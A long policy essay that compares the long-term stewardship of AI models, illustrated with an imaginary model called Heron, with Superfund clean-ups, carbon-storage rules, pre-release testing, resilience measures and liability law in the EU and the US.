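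The European Commission does have the power to reopen a decision. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is less clear that the Commission could review many models in depth, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026,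 *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### The European code of practice

Providers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with Article 55, although the European Parliament points out that following it creates no legal presumption of compliance. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) contains much of Heron's file under other names. Before releasing a model, a provider that signs the code has to send the AI Office a report comparing the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. The report also lists foreseeable conditions under which the provider's case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

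After release, the provider must give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already judged safe. The code also requires the provider to define internal responsibilities clearly, for example by appointing an executive who monitors risk and isn't responsible for developing products. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the provider must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It has five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights.

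The schedule for updating the report is weaker. Six-monthly updates apply only to a provider's most capable models, so Heron would no longer be covered from 2029, just as its filter was going out of date. A provider can also skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed. This exemption could apply to Heron in July 2027, when the model was the same and only the attacks had improved. Another clause does require an update when there are reasonable grounds to think the safety case has been materially undermined, and it gives better testing methods as an example. But this relies on the provider noticing those grounds, whereas one purpose of a scheduled review is to make someone check even when there is no obvious reason to.

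The code's rule on security is closer to stewardship. Providers must protect a model's weights until they securely delete them or make them public, however old the model is. They are exempt if anyone can already download a more capable model, presumably because guarding the weaker one would achieve little. The exemption is sensible as long as the comparison covers the dangerous skill, since a model could be worse than a downloadable one at most things and still better at virology.

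### Other software and American law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act shows how a law can require manufacturers to maintain a product long after they sell it. As adopted in 2024, it covers devices and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must deal with security flaws for a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. They must also tell buyers the end date at the time of purchase. The law mostly excludes services that people reach only through a website, so it would rarely cover a hosted model directly. Basing the support period on expected use works reasonably well for a router, which is mostly a danger to its owner and the networks it connects to, but a model's weights could still help an attacker years after the last customer left.

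The United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of August 2026 (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*), and states supply many of the binding rules. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As signed, it requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to issue a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. They must also review their framework each year, but the law sets no schedule for retesting older models.

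New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also setting up an office that resembles a steward's. Developers have to register with it, and it made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The register would give the state a list of the companies responsible, though a list of models and their remaining hazards would be more useful for stewardship.

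### After a model is withdrawn

The gaps are widest after a model is withdrawn. A provider that signed the European code must still protect the weights, and must keep its technical records for at least ten years after the model first went on the market. But none of these rules clearly requires a provider to tell a regulator how many copies remain, prove that it has deleted them, or arrange for someone to take over if it goes bankrupt. The last two entries in Heron's file therefore have almost no basis in current law.

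Frimpong's *AI Debris* (2026) makes the most direct argument for duties after an AI system is withdrawn. He thinks AI governance wrongly treats withdrawal as a technical shutdown. He uses "AI debris" for what a system leaves behind in an institution: distorted records, altered routines, lost skills, damaged trust, unclear responsibility and uncompensated victims. His best-documented example is a Dutch tax-authority algorithm that flagged childcare benefit claims as possible fraud between 2013 and 2019. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned in January 2021, well after the authority had stopped using the algorithm, and reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

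Frimpong uses "capability debris" to mean employees who have lost the ability to work without the system, not latent capabilities in a model. A withdrawn model's weights are also much easier to deal with than lost public trust, because they do no harm while they sit on a disk and a steward can count the copies and delete them. But his point about responsibility still applies. Once a system is switched off, its staff move on and nobody may have the job of dealing with what remains.

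Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol for withdrawal that includes preserving the system's records, reviewing past incidents and near misses, and naming an officer responsible for the remaining risk. He warns that documenting failures creates evidence for lawsuits, so the organisations with the least to hide are the most likely to volunteer. He would therefore make the protocol a condition of licences or large contracts and give some legal protection to honest reports, as aviation does. Stewardship of models would face the same problem, so Heron's provider has to be better off reporting the new attack in July 2027 than keeping quiet about it.

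## Two cases against relying on containment

Advocates of stewardship accept that the harmful capability will stay in the model. Two groups of critics think this is a mistake. One wants developers either to keep the capability out of the model or not to release the model. The other expects the capability to spread whatever any one developer does, and would rather put the effort into defences.

### Superfund's preference for treatment

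American environmental law once leaned towards the first group. When Congress amended the Superfund law in 1986, it added the five-year review but also told EPA to prefer remedies that "permanently and significantly reduce the volume, toxicity, or mobility" of hazardous substances. A cap doesn't reduce the waste's volume or toxicity, and it limits mobility only while somebody maintains it.

*Superfund Matures Gracefully*, a 2003 article by Jay Vandeven, Mike Tilchin and Robert Harris in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the use of treatment, such as incinerating contaminated soil or drawing solvent vapour out of the ground, then rose sharply until the early 1990s. After that, several policy changes made it easier to leave waste where it was. From 1990, EPA had to weigh the dust and fumes that excavation would release. Until 1995, its risk assessments usually assumed that families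 would one day live on a site, however unlikely that was. New guidance let it assume that a factory site would stay a factory site, which often justified a cheaper clean-up. EPA also came to expect treatment or removal mainly where the cancer risk exceeded one in a thousand. Below that, a ban on drinking-water wells might be enough.

The three authors think these changes made the programme more rational, and each change does look sensible on its own. But all of them replaced present work with future care, and the authors found that "far too few resources" went to that care. *Vulnerabilities and Uncertainties in Long-Term Stewardship* (Travis 2006) describes the same move towards containment and attributes it mainly to high costs and technical difficulty. Planners still aimed to declare sites "cleaned up and closed", although the contained waste could escape for as long as it stayed there.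 Travis wanted planners to design clean-ups around the later care, which is an argument for doing stewardship properly. Advocates of prevention can draw the harsher lesson that even with a legal preference for treatment, officials moved towards containment because it was cheaper at the time.

### Keeping the capability out

For AI, the most direct kind of prevention is to filter hazardous texts out of the training data. Retraining can undo a model's refusals, but a capability that the model never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user", according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The paper comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Z.AI has a practical reason to care about filtering, because it publishes the weights of some of its models and needs safeguards that still work afterwards.

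Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They call careful selection of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

Filtering would also have avoided most of the work described in the file for Heron, the imaginary model. If Heron had never learned any virology, the company could have neglected it from 2029 with little danger of that kind.

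Tse and colleagues don't think filtering is sufficient. A user can paste a virology paper into the prompt, and a filtered model may be able to work with it. Researchers also can't yet reliably tell which texts produce which abilities. Developers who filter would still need other safeguards, though perhaps fewer.

### Deciding before release

If a model already has a harmful capability, the remaining way to prevent harm is not to release the model. Since a developer can't recall published weights, Tse and colleagues want a stricter standard for models whose weights will become public. A capability that would be acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in an open-weight one. Testers should measure what a skilled and well-funded team could get from the weights by retraining them, rather than how the model behaves at release.

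If a model crosses a red line on this test, the developer suspends the release. In less serious cases, the developer can release the model in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, who tested it under controlled conditions. The company then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants governments to make decisions like these binding. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from earlier in 2026, compares the most capable models to aeroplanes and proposes that qualified outsiders test each one for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, loss of human control, and the ability to automate research that makes the other risks worse. If a model failed, the government could have its release "blocked or reversed".

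In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would intervene earlier still. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would have to test each frontier model. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
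- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model might have to wait for a set period before anyone used it to improve later models.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training matters because a rule that covers only releases can't help if the weights are stolen before release. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the essay, gives this as one reason for covering internal models. Amodei also argues that voluntary restraint isn't enough, since one company that ignores it could put the public at risk. His own company's restraint has been modest so far. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security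 of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei has a commercial interest in these rules, which would bind his competitors as well as Anthropic. His proposals also stop short of full prevention. Parekh reports that Amodei would block models whose capabilities exceed a threshold without matching safety and security. A model with extensive knowledge of virology could therefore still be allowed if its safeguards were strong enough, and somebody would have to maintain them afterwards. Amodei's proposals would change who decides whether to allow a model and how early they decide.

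### How a promise of later care makes approval easier

If the regulator in January 2027 could only approve or refuse Heron, it would have to decide whether the public could live with a model that answers 60 of the 100 virology questions once its safeguards fail. Stewardship adds an easier option, approving the model now and retesting it every six months. The company starts earning money at once and the regulator avoids a fight. Most of the burden falls on whoever holds the relevant jobs in 2029 and 2033. By then hospitals and software firms may depend on the model, so withdrawing it would be much harder than refusing it in 2027. Advocates of prevention fear that regulators would choose stewardship nearly every time, even for models they would otherwise have refused.

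The Superfund record gives this fear some support. EPA approved more containment, and funding for later care did not keep up. But it is hard to show that the promise of reviews caused the shift, because treatment was already expensive and Congress created the reviews in the same law as the preference for treatment. If EPA had insisted on treatment everywhere, some sites would probably have waited years longer without even a cap. The fear seems best founded for open-weight models, because later care cannot reverse the approval.

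Advocates of stewardship can reply that prevention comes too late for many models. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that some models already surpass PhD-level experts on certain biological and chemical benchmarks, and that developers distribute such capabilities with safeguards people can consistently get around. Better filtering in 2027 won't change models already in use. Prevention also covers only the hazards that testers think to look for. At Love Canal, for example, the original remedy did not account for forever chemicals.

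A regulator could also guard against easy approvals by making the developer set out the full cost of later care before approval, and by refusing any release for which later care would be impossible. This would help only if the regulator were willing to reject applications.

### Capabilities that get cheaper

The critics on the other side think prevention and stewardship both wrongly assume that controlling particular models will control the capability. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why such control may not last. Training the most advanced model of the day takes an ever larger computing cluster, which a government can find and watch. But once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming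 chip. Misuse depends on a fixed level of ability, so a model that could help a novice make smallpox would be just as dangerous when it was three years out of date.

Toner asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear bomb took less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

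The early figures fit this pattern. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. More recently, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. Their estimate relies on common benchmarks, so the gap could differ for a skill like virology that some developers filter out. But if the gap is similar, anyone could download a model as capable as Heron in virology from 2028, even if Heron's owner guarded that ability faultlessly until 2033.

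### Defences that work against any model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for giving up on containment. They use "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear policy, for attempts to limit who can get powerful AI. These include banning open weights, removing capabilities through "forgetting" techniques, and restricting how customers retrain a model. Their objection to nonproliferation therefore covers unlearning and much of what a steward would do.

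Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures are brittle. If someone steals the weights or finds a much cheaper way to train a model, the protection fails all at once, and there may be few other defenses because everyone was relying on it. To maintain it, governments would need more and more power over what companies may publish and what researchers may share. They would rather invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

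Bernardi and colleagues break this down into practical steps. They take the spread of a capability as given and look for later points to intervene. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff in order to steal its secrets. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by making staff contact details harder to find. It can train staff to recognise such emails and let only a few employees open the most sensitive files. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief gains less.

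The equivalent measures against biological weapons would include screening orders at companies that make synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. Public-health agencies could try to detect outbreaks earlier, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many strains. Toner offers a similar list, but warns that she isn't an expert in biosecurity. These defences would help whether the attacker had used Heron, a downloaded model or a textbook.

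The best evidence for resilience comes from software. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was less secure than this suggests, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites.

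It is less clear that biology would follow the same pattern. A software company can send out a repair overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act on those now. Even in software, repairs may not keep pace with the discovery of flaws. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new AI models abruptly raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. A large technology firm may be able to fix flaws as they are found, but a school or a small hospital often can't.

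### The value of open models

Critics of containment see open-weight models as part of the defence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when many products depend on one company's model, a single flaw exposes all of them, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Open models give customers alternatives and let outside researchers study safety with access that otherwise only staff at a few companies have. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that openness might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever exists. They recommend promoting openness cautiously and being ready to change course.

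Tse and colleagues want strict decisions before release, but they list many of the same benefits. An organisation with sensitive data can run an open model on its own premises, and speakers of a small language can adapt one that a commercial provider would never improve for them.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues against relying on containment from the point of view of countries that can't train their own models. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI uses. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power. A country without such chips can still download a small model and adapt it. If richer countries block such downloads, Gomes expects people to turn to unauthorised tools and to foreign providers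 with less oversight. Restrictions could then reduce what regulators see without reducing the risk by much.

The evidence for this is indirect. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted chips, and in a survey of cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people get around restrictions, but not that stopping the publication of weights would put dangerous capabilities in more hands. A downloaded model also already runs where its developer can't see it.

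Gomes accepts that open weights let people remove safeguards, and proposes moving the controls into the chips. New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and check in regularly with a licensing authority. They would lose some functions if they failed to check in. This is still containment, with the chip as the barrier instead of the model. Older chips would keep working without these controls for years.

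### Using containment to buy time

Containment may be worth having even if it is bound to fail eventually. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point at which almost anyone can get one. Defenders can use that period to prepare because they know what is coming. She supports limited efforts to lengthen it, for example by keeping the newest models private while open equivalents lag behind. She also wants tests that give earlier warning of dangerous abilities. Heron's file would serve both purposes, since its restrictions delay access and public-health agencies can learn from its score of 60 what freely available models may soon be able to do.

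On this view, a steward would protect a model until the defences were ready rather than for as long as the weights existed. Kapoor and Narayanan are more doubtful, but they agree that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing before release could give defenders more time.

The time helps only if people use it to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that governments have invested little in resilience, which requires money and cooperation from many agencies and industries, whereas restricting a handful of AI companies takes far less coordination. Toner adds that very fast progress could make the buffers too short to help much. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI system that had escaped human control.

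Some organisations want to combine several approaches. Anthropic's policy framework for governments (2026) pairs testing duties for developers with public investment in resilience. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues made resilience a separate research area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom to publish and to build is worth giving up for safety. The rest depends on four questions of fact:

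1. Is the capability gone or only hidden, and can anyone tell? If testers can't tell, a regulator won't know whether a developer has prevented a hazard or merely covered it up.
2. Can a hazard that can be copied be contained? Stewardship needs the answer to be yes for at least some models and for long enough to matter. Advocates of resilience doubt it.
3. Can periodic review catch a failure in time? Contaminated groundwater may take years to reach a well, but a new way around a model's refusals can spread in a day.
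4. Will anyone keep watch for decades? Advocates of prevention expect money and attention to run out, as they have at some Superfund sites. Advocates of resilience might answer that nobody will need to, because equally capable models will be freely available long before then.

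## The case for making developers pay for later harm

Stewardship costs money every year. A failure could cost far more, and by the time one happens, the developer may have withdrawn the model or gone bankrupt. Environmental law tries to deal with this problem by making whoever left a hazard behind pay if it escapes. Several lawyers and campaigners want similar liability for AI developers, partly to compensate victims and partly because a company that expects to pay for harm has more reason to prevent it.

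### Who pays under Superfund

Suppose three factories sent solvent to the landfill outside the small town in the 1960s, and two of them have since gone bankrupt. EPA's *Superfund Liability* explains how much the third may have to pay. Its liability is strict, so it has to pay even if it was careful and followed the standards of its industry. Liability is also joint and several, so if nobody can separate the harm from each factory's waste, EPA can recover the entire cost from the third factory. Liability is also retroactive, so the factory has to pay even though it stopped dumping before Congress passed the law in 1980.

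The landfill's present owner, its owner at the time of the dumping and any haulier who chose the site could also be liable. If nobody liable can pay, a federal trust fund can cover the clean-up, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The rules of proof also favour the government. EPA only has to find waste of the same type as the third factory's solvent at a site with a leak or the threat of one. It doesn't have to show that the factory's own solvent leaked. The factory can still argue that its share of the harm is separate from the rest. *Tomorrow's News Today* (2014), an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, reports that the Supreme Court had recently revived that argument.

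Ordinary lawsuits had achieved little before this. In *From Comprehensive Liability to Climate Liability*, Moffa (2023) finds that suits over contaminated property were rare before 1980. Three years later, an official study group concluded that private claimants still faced substantial barriers.

### Reopening a settlement

A company that pays for a clean-up wants to know that it won't have to pay again, so the government can promise not to sue it over the same site. Under the U.S. Code's *Settlements* section, which Congress added in 1986, the promise must usually contain an exception, called a reopener, for conditions that nobody knew about when the government certified the work as complete. EPA's *Superfund Program; Covenants Not To Sue* (1987) added another for when new information shows that the remedy no longer protects people. EPA had previously reserved the right to return only if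 the danger was "imminent and substantial".

Reopeners can be expensive for the polluter. A maker of electrical capacitors discharged PCBs, long-lasting chemicals that probably cause cancer, into New Bedford Harbor in Massachusetts. Its corporate successor, AVX, settled with the government in 1992 for $66 million plus interest. The agreement contained a reopener for clean-up costs above $130.5 million, according to Mondaq's *Settling Water-Based Superfund Liabilities*. Twenty years later AVX agreed to pay another $366.25 million plus interest, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *AVX Corp. to Pay $366 Million in Settlement*. The department expected the money to cut the remaining clean-up from 40 years or more to between five and seven. A court approved the deal (EPA, *Community Update*, 2013). Mondaq's article treats the case as a warning to companies about cost reopeners, but without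 one the public would have had to pay that money or wait decades for the clean-up.

The government's promise is also more complete when the clean-up is more permanent. If a company destroys the hazardous substances, so that no significant risk remains, the government must release it from future liability for that part of the work.

This seems to be the Superfund rule most worth copying for AI. A developer that removed virology knowledge from its model could get a full release from liability, while one that only suppressed it would stay liable. The approval of Heron, the imaginary model, would include a reopener, which the July 2027 attack would trigger. But the rule would work only if testers could tell removal from suppression.

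### When the state takes over a carbon store

Carbon storage companies inject carbon dioxide deep underground to keep it out of the atmosphere. Havercroft and Trabucchi (2024), in *Long-Term Stewardship and Liability*, cite an estimate that a well-run site will hold it for 10,000 years or longer. No company can promise to last that long, so the law has to settle when a company may hand over the site. The European Union's *Directive 2009/31/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) sets out the steps:

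1. Before injecting anything, the operator shows that it has money or a guarantee to cover all its obligations. The amount changes as estimates of the risk and the cost change.
2. During injection, the operator compares the movement of the carbon dioxide with its forecast and updates its monitoring plan at least every five years. If there is a leak, it must tell the authority immediately and fix the problem. If it fails to, the authority does the work and sends it the bill.
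3. After closing the site, the operator seals it, removes the equipment, and goes on monitoring and repairing.
4. The operator can apply to hand over the site after at least 20 years, or sooner if the authority is already convinced that the carbon dioxide will stay put. Its report has to show that the carbon dioxide behaved as forecast, that there is no detectable leakage and that the site is becoming stable.
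5. Before the transfer, the operator pays a contribution that covers at least 30 years of expected monitoring.
6. After the transfer, the state pays for further problems unless the operator was at fault, for example because it was negligent or hid information.

The operator therefore has to prove containment and pay before its responsibility ends. In Heron's file, a public office takes over the last copy from a bankrupt company in 2033. Under rules like these, the office could have drawn on a guarantee in place since January 2027.

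The comparison with a forecast is harder to apply to AI models. Geologists can predict how carbon dioxide will move through rock and then check their prediction for 20 years. Nobody can similarly predict when someone will find a new way around a model's refusals, so 20 years without an incident would be much weaker evidence about the following year. For a hosted model, deleting every copy is probably a better condition for ending liability than a waiting period.

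### The dispute over releasing operators

American law is less settled about what happens after closure. The Great Plains Institute and Environmental Defense Fund's *Approaches to Long-Term Liability of Class VI Injection Wells* (2024) explains the federal rules for carbon wells. Injection may last 10 to 20 years, followed by 10 to 50 years or more of monitoring. Once the regulator approves the closure, the operator gets its financial guarantee back and its routine duties end. But victims may still be able to sue the operator, and EPA can order it to act if escaping fluid seriously threatens drinking water.

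Some states release operators from more than this. Louisiana generally frees them from civil, criminal and contractual liability after closure, unless they broke the rules or hid important facts. Colorado's law explicitly keeps liability with the operator. Supporters of a release argue that investors won't finance a project with an open-ended risk.

Havercroft and Trabucchi reply that a broad release creates moral hazard because an operator that expects the state to pay for a leak has less reason to choose a good site. They would release an operator only from regulatory claims, and only if it hadn't broken the rules or supplied false information and enough money was available. The Great Plains Institute and Environmental Defense Fund recommend much the same, but the two papers aren't independent because the Environmental Defense Fund supported both.

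Havercroft and Trabucchi also oppose a flat fee per ton of carbon dioxide, because a careless operator would pay the same rate as a careful one. A flat fee per AI model would have the same fault. Regulators could instead base the fee on how much harmful capability a model's safeguards suppress. For Heron, that was the difference between 60 correct answers and 2.

### How much to set aside

The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose that looking after a model costs $2 million a year and that the money set aside earns 2 per cent a year after inflation. The fund needed for 20 years of care is

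$2 million × (1 − 1.02<sup>−20</sup>) ÷ 0.02 ≈ $33 million.

After 20 years the fund is empty. To pay for care forever, it must cover each year's costs from its earnings alone, which requires $2 million ÷ 0.02 = $100 million. Paying for 30 years of care, the minimum in the carbon directive, would take about $45 million.

The amount needed to fund permanent care depends heavily on the rate of return, and at 1 per cent it would be $200 million. The yearly cost is also a guess, probably too high for a copy stored on a disk and perhaps too low for a hosted model that specialists regularly attack. Still, a large developer could afford any of these sums, and the fund would remain if the developer went bankrupt. Paying for the damage after a serious failure would be much harder.

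### Strict liability for AI developers

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil writes that an American harmed by AI would mostly have to rely on negligence law. The victim has to prove that the developer failed to take an established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Courts interpret this narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding, but not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether Heron's developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released a model that knew so much virology. Weil thinks the usual precautions may not be good enough, in which case a developer could take all of them, contribute to a disaster and owe nothing.

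Weil wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced models like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law calls these activities abnormally dangerous and applies strict liability, which means that people who engage in them must pay for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, however careful they were. Courts could apply this rule to AI without a new law, but they may not want to. Moffa reports that courts have narrowed the category over time, and that after the Superfund law passed, they became more reluctant to use strict liability in cases outside it.

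New legislation would be more certain. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills that American states could adopt. One of them, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would impose strict liability for disasters such as the death of at least 100 people or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. It covers developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in a training run. If several of them contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them, which could then seek a share from the others. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and developers couldn't pass the cost on to them by contract.

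As training becomes more efficient, a developer could produce the same dangerous ability with computing power below the threshold and avoid paying for later harm.

Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* covers smaller harms too. The bill would define advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. To decide whether a model was defective, courts would consider, among other things, how well its safeguards resisted known attacks and retraining, and whether the developer monitored it after release. Developers would have to keep their test results and incident reports for at least six years. If the records were missing, a court could assume they would have counted against the developer. This would partly answer Frimpong's worry that honest records mainly help people who sue, because destroying the records could be worse for the developer than keeping them.

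The bill would apply to models already on the market, but only for harm after it took effect. Superfund's retroactive liability went much further.

### Losses larger than the company

Strict liability works less well when a company can't pay for all the damage it causes. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than the $10 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is 1 per cent of that, or $0.1 billion. The public bears the other $0.9 billion.

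This gives the company too little financial reason to be careful. If a precaution costing $200 million halved the chance of disaster, it would save society $500 million on average but the company only $50 million. A company that cared only about its shareholders wouldn't pay for it.

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, on top of ordinary compensation. Suppose a terrorist gets help from Heron, but the attack fails after injuring three people. The developer would compensate the three and also pay for the risk of a much larger attack that it created by releasing Heron. In the $10 billion example, if near misses were ten times as likely as the disaster, each would need a punitive award of about $9 billion to make up the missing $0.9 billion. The company could just about pay that. If near misses were no more common than disasters, the award would have to be $90 billion, and the method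 would fail because the company could not pay, a limit Weil accepts. Near misses involving a suppressed capability may also stay hidden, since a terrorist whose experiment fails in a garage may injure no one who could sue.

Friedman proposes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that the other leading AI companies pay whatever the responsible company can't. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, so rivals would have a reason to watch one another and share safety methods. Risk is hard to measure, though. Friedman suggests a formula based on figures such as computing power and revenue, but a large, careful company might then pay more than a small, reckless one. The largest disasters could also cost more than the whole industry can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

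Insurance could spread some of the cost. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) reports that insurers are trying out policies for losses from chatbot errors. For catastrophes such as nuclear accidents, the state often has to pay for losses that private insurers won't cover. American law also caps the liability of nuclear plants. Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the main aim is to compensate victims, but not if the aim is to make developers avoid catastrophes.

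### The European directive

From 9 December 2026, Europeans will be able to sue over AI under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and leaves other claims under national law in place. The text, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, treats software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It also treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, so it seems to cover a hosted model like Heron.

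Its treatment of updates is close to stewardship. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. Manufacturers can normally argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. But the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* shows that this defence also depends on what could be discovered while the manufacturer still controlled the product. In July 2027, Heron's developer couldn't rely only on what was known in January. The eight months without filter updates in 2029 could also count against the developer.

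The directive has significant gaps. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), it covers harm to people but not money lost through an AI agent. It would therefore probably do little for a company robbed by hackers. It also excludes information from the definition of a product, and a developer might argue that instructions for growing a virus are information. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would block that argument by treating a model's output as part of the product.

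A victim normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*. There is also a final limit of 10 years from the product's release, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. If each of the rules so far applied to Heron, which came out in January 2027 and closed in 2030, its developer's liability would end at very different times:

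| Rule | When liability would end |
|---|---|
| Superfund | No fixed date, unless the government grants a full release |
| EU carbon storage directive | Normally 2050 at the earliest |
| EU Product Liability Directive | January 2037, or January 2052 for slow injuries |
| Catastrophe bill, hosted model | No fixed date, but victims have six years to sue after discovering the injury |
| Catastrophe bill, published weights | For any harm after January 2032 |

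Many countries are late in putting the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished, twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Januschewsky reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Victims in a late country may have to rely on its older law for now, because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies directly. National rules will also differ. Finland, for example, won't let manufacturers use the defence that a defect was undiscoverable.

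The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them last year. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. Part of the dispute is about harm that occurs before a product goes on sale, which product liability doesn't obviously cover. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have made the question of who is responsible during testing more urgent.

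### Proving which model caused the harm

Suppose investigators find virology notes on the computer of an attacker who used Heron, two other models and a textbook. A victim who had to prove that Heron supplied the crucial step would probably lose.

Under Superfund's rule, all three developers would be liable if each model could have supplied that step. This would help victims, but it would be harsher on developers than the original rule is on factories, because the third factory did send solvent to the landfill, whereas one of the three models may have refused every request. For a hosted model, logs could show whether it supplied the step. The EU directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect or its link to the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the attacker ran a downloaded model at home, there may be no logs.

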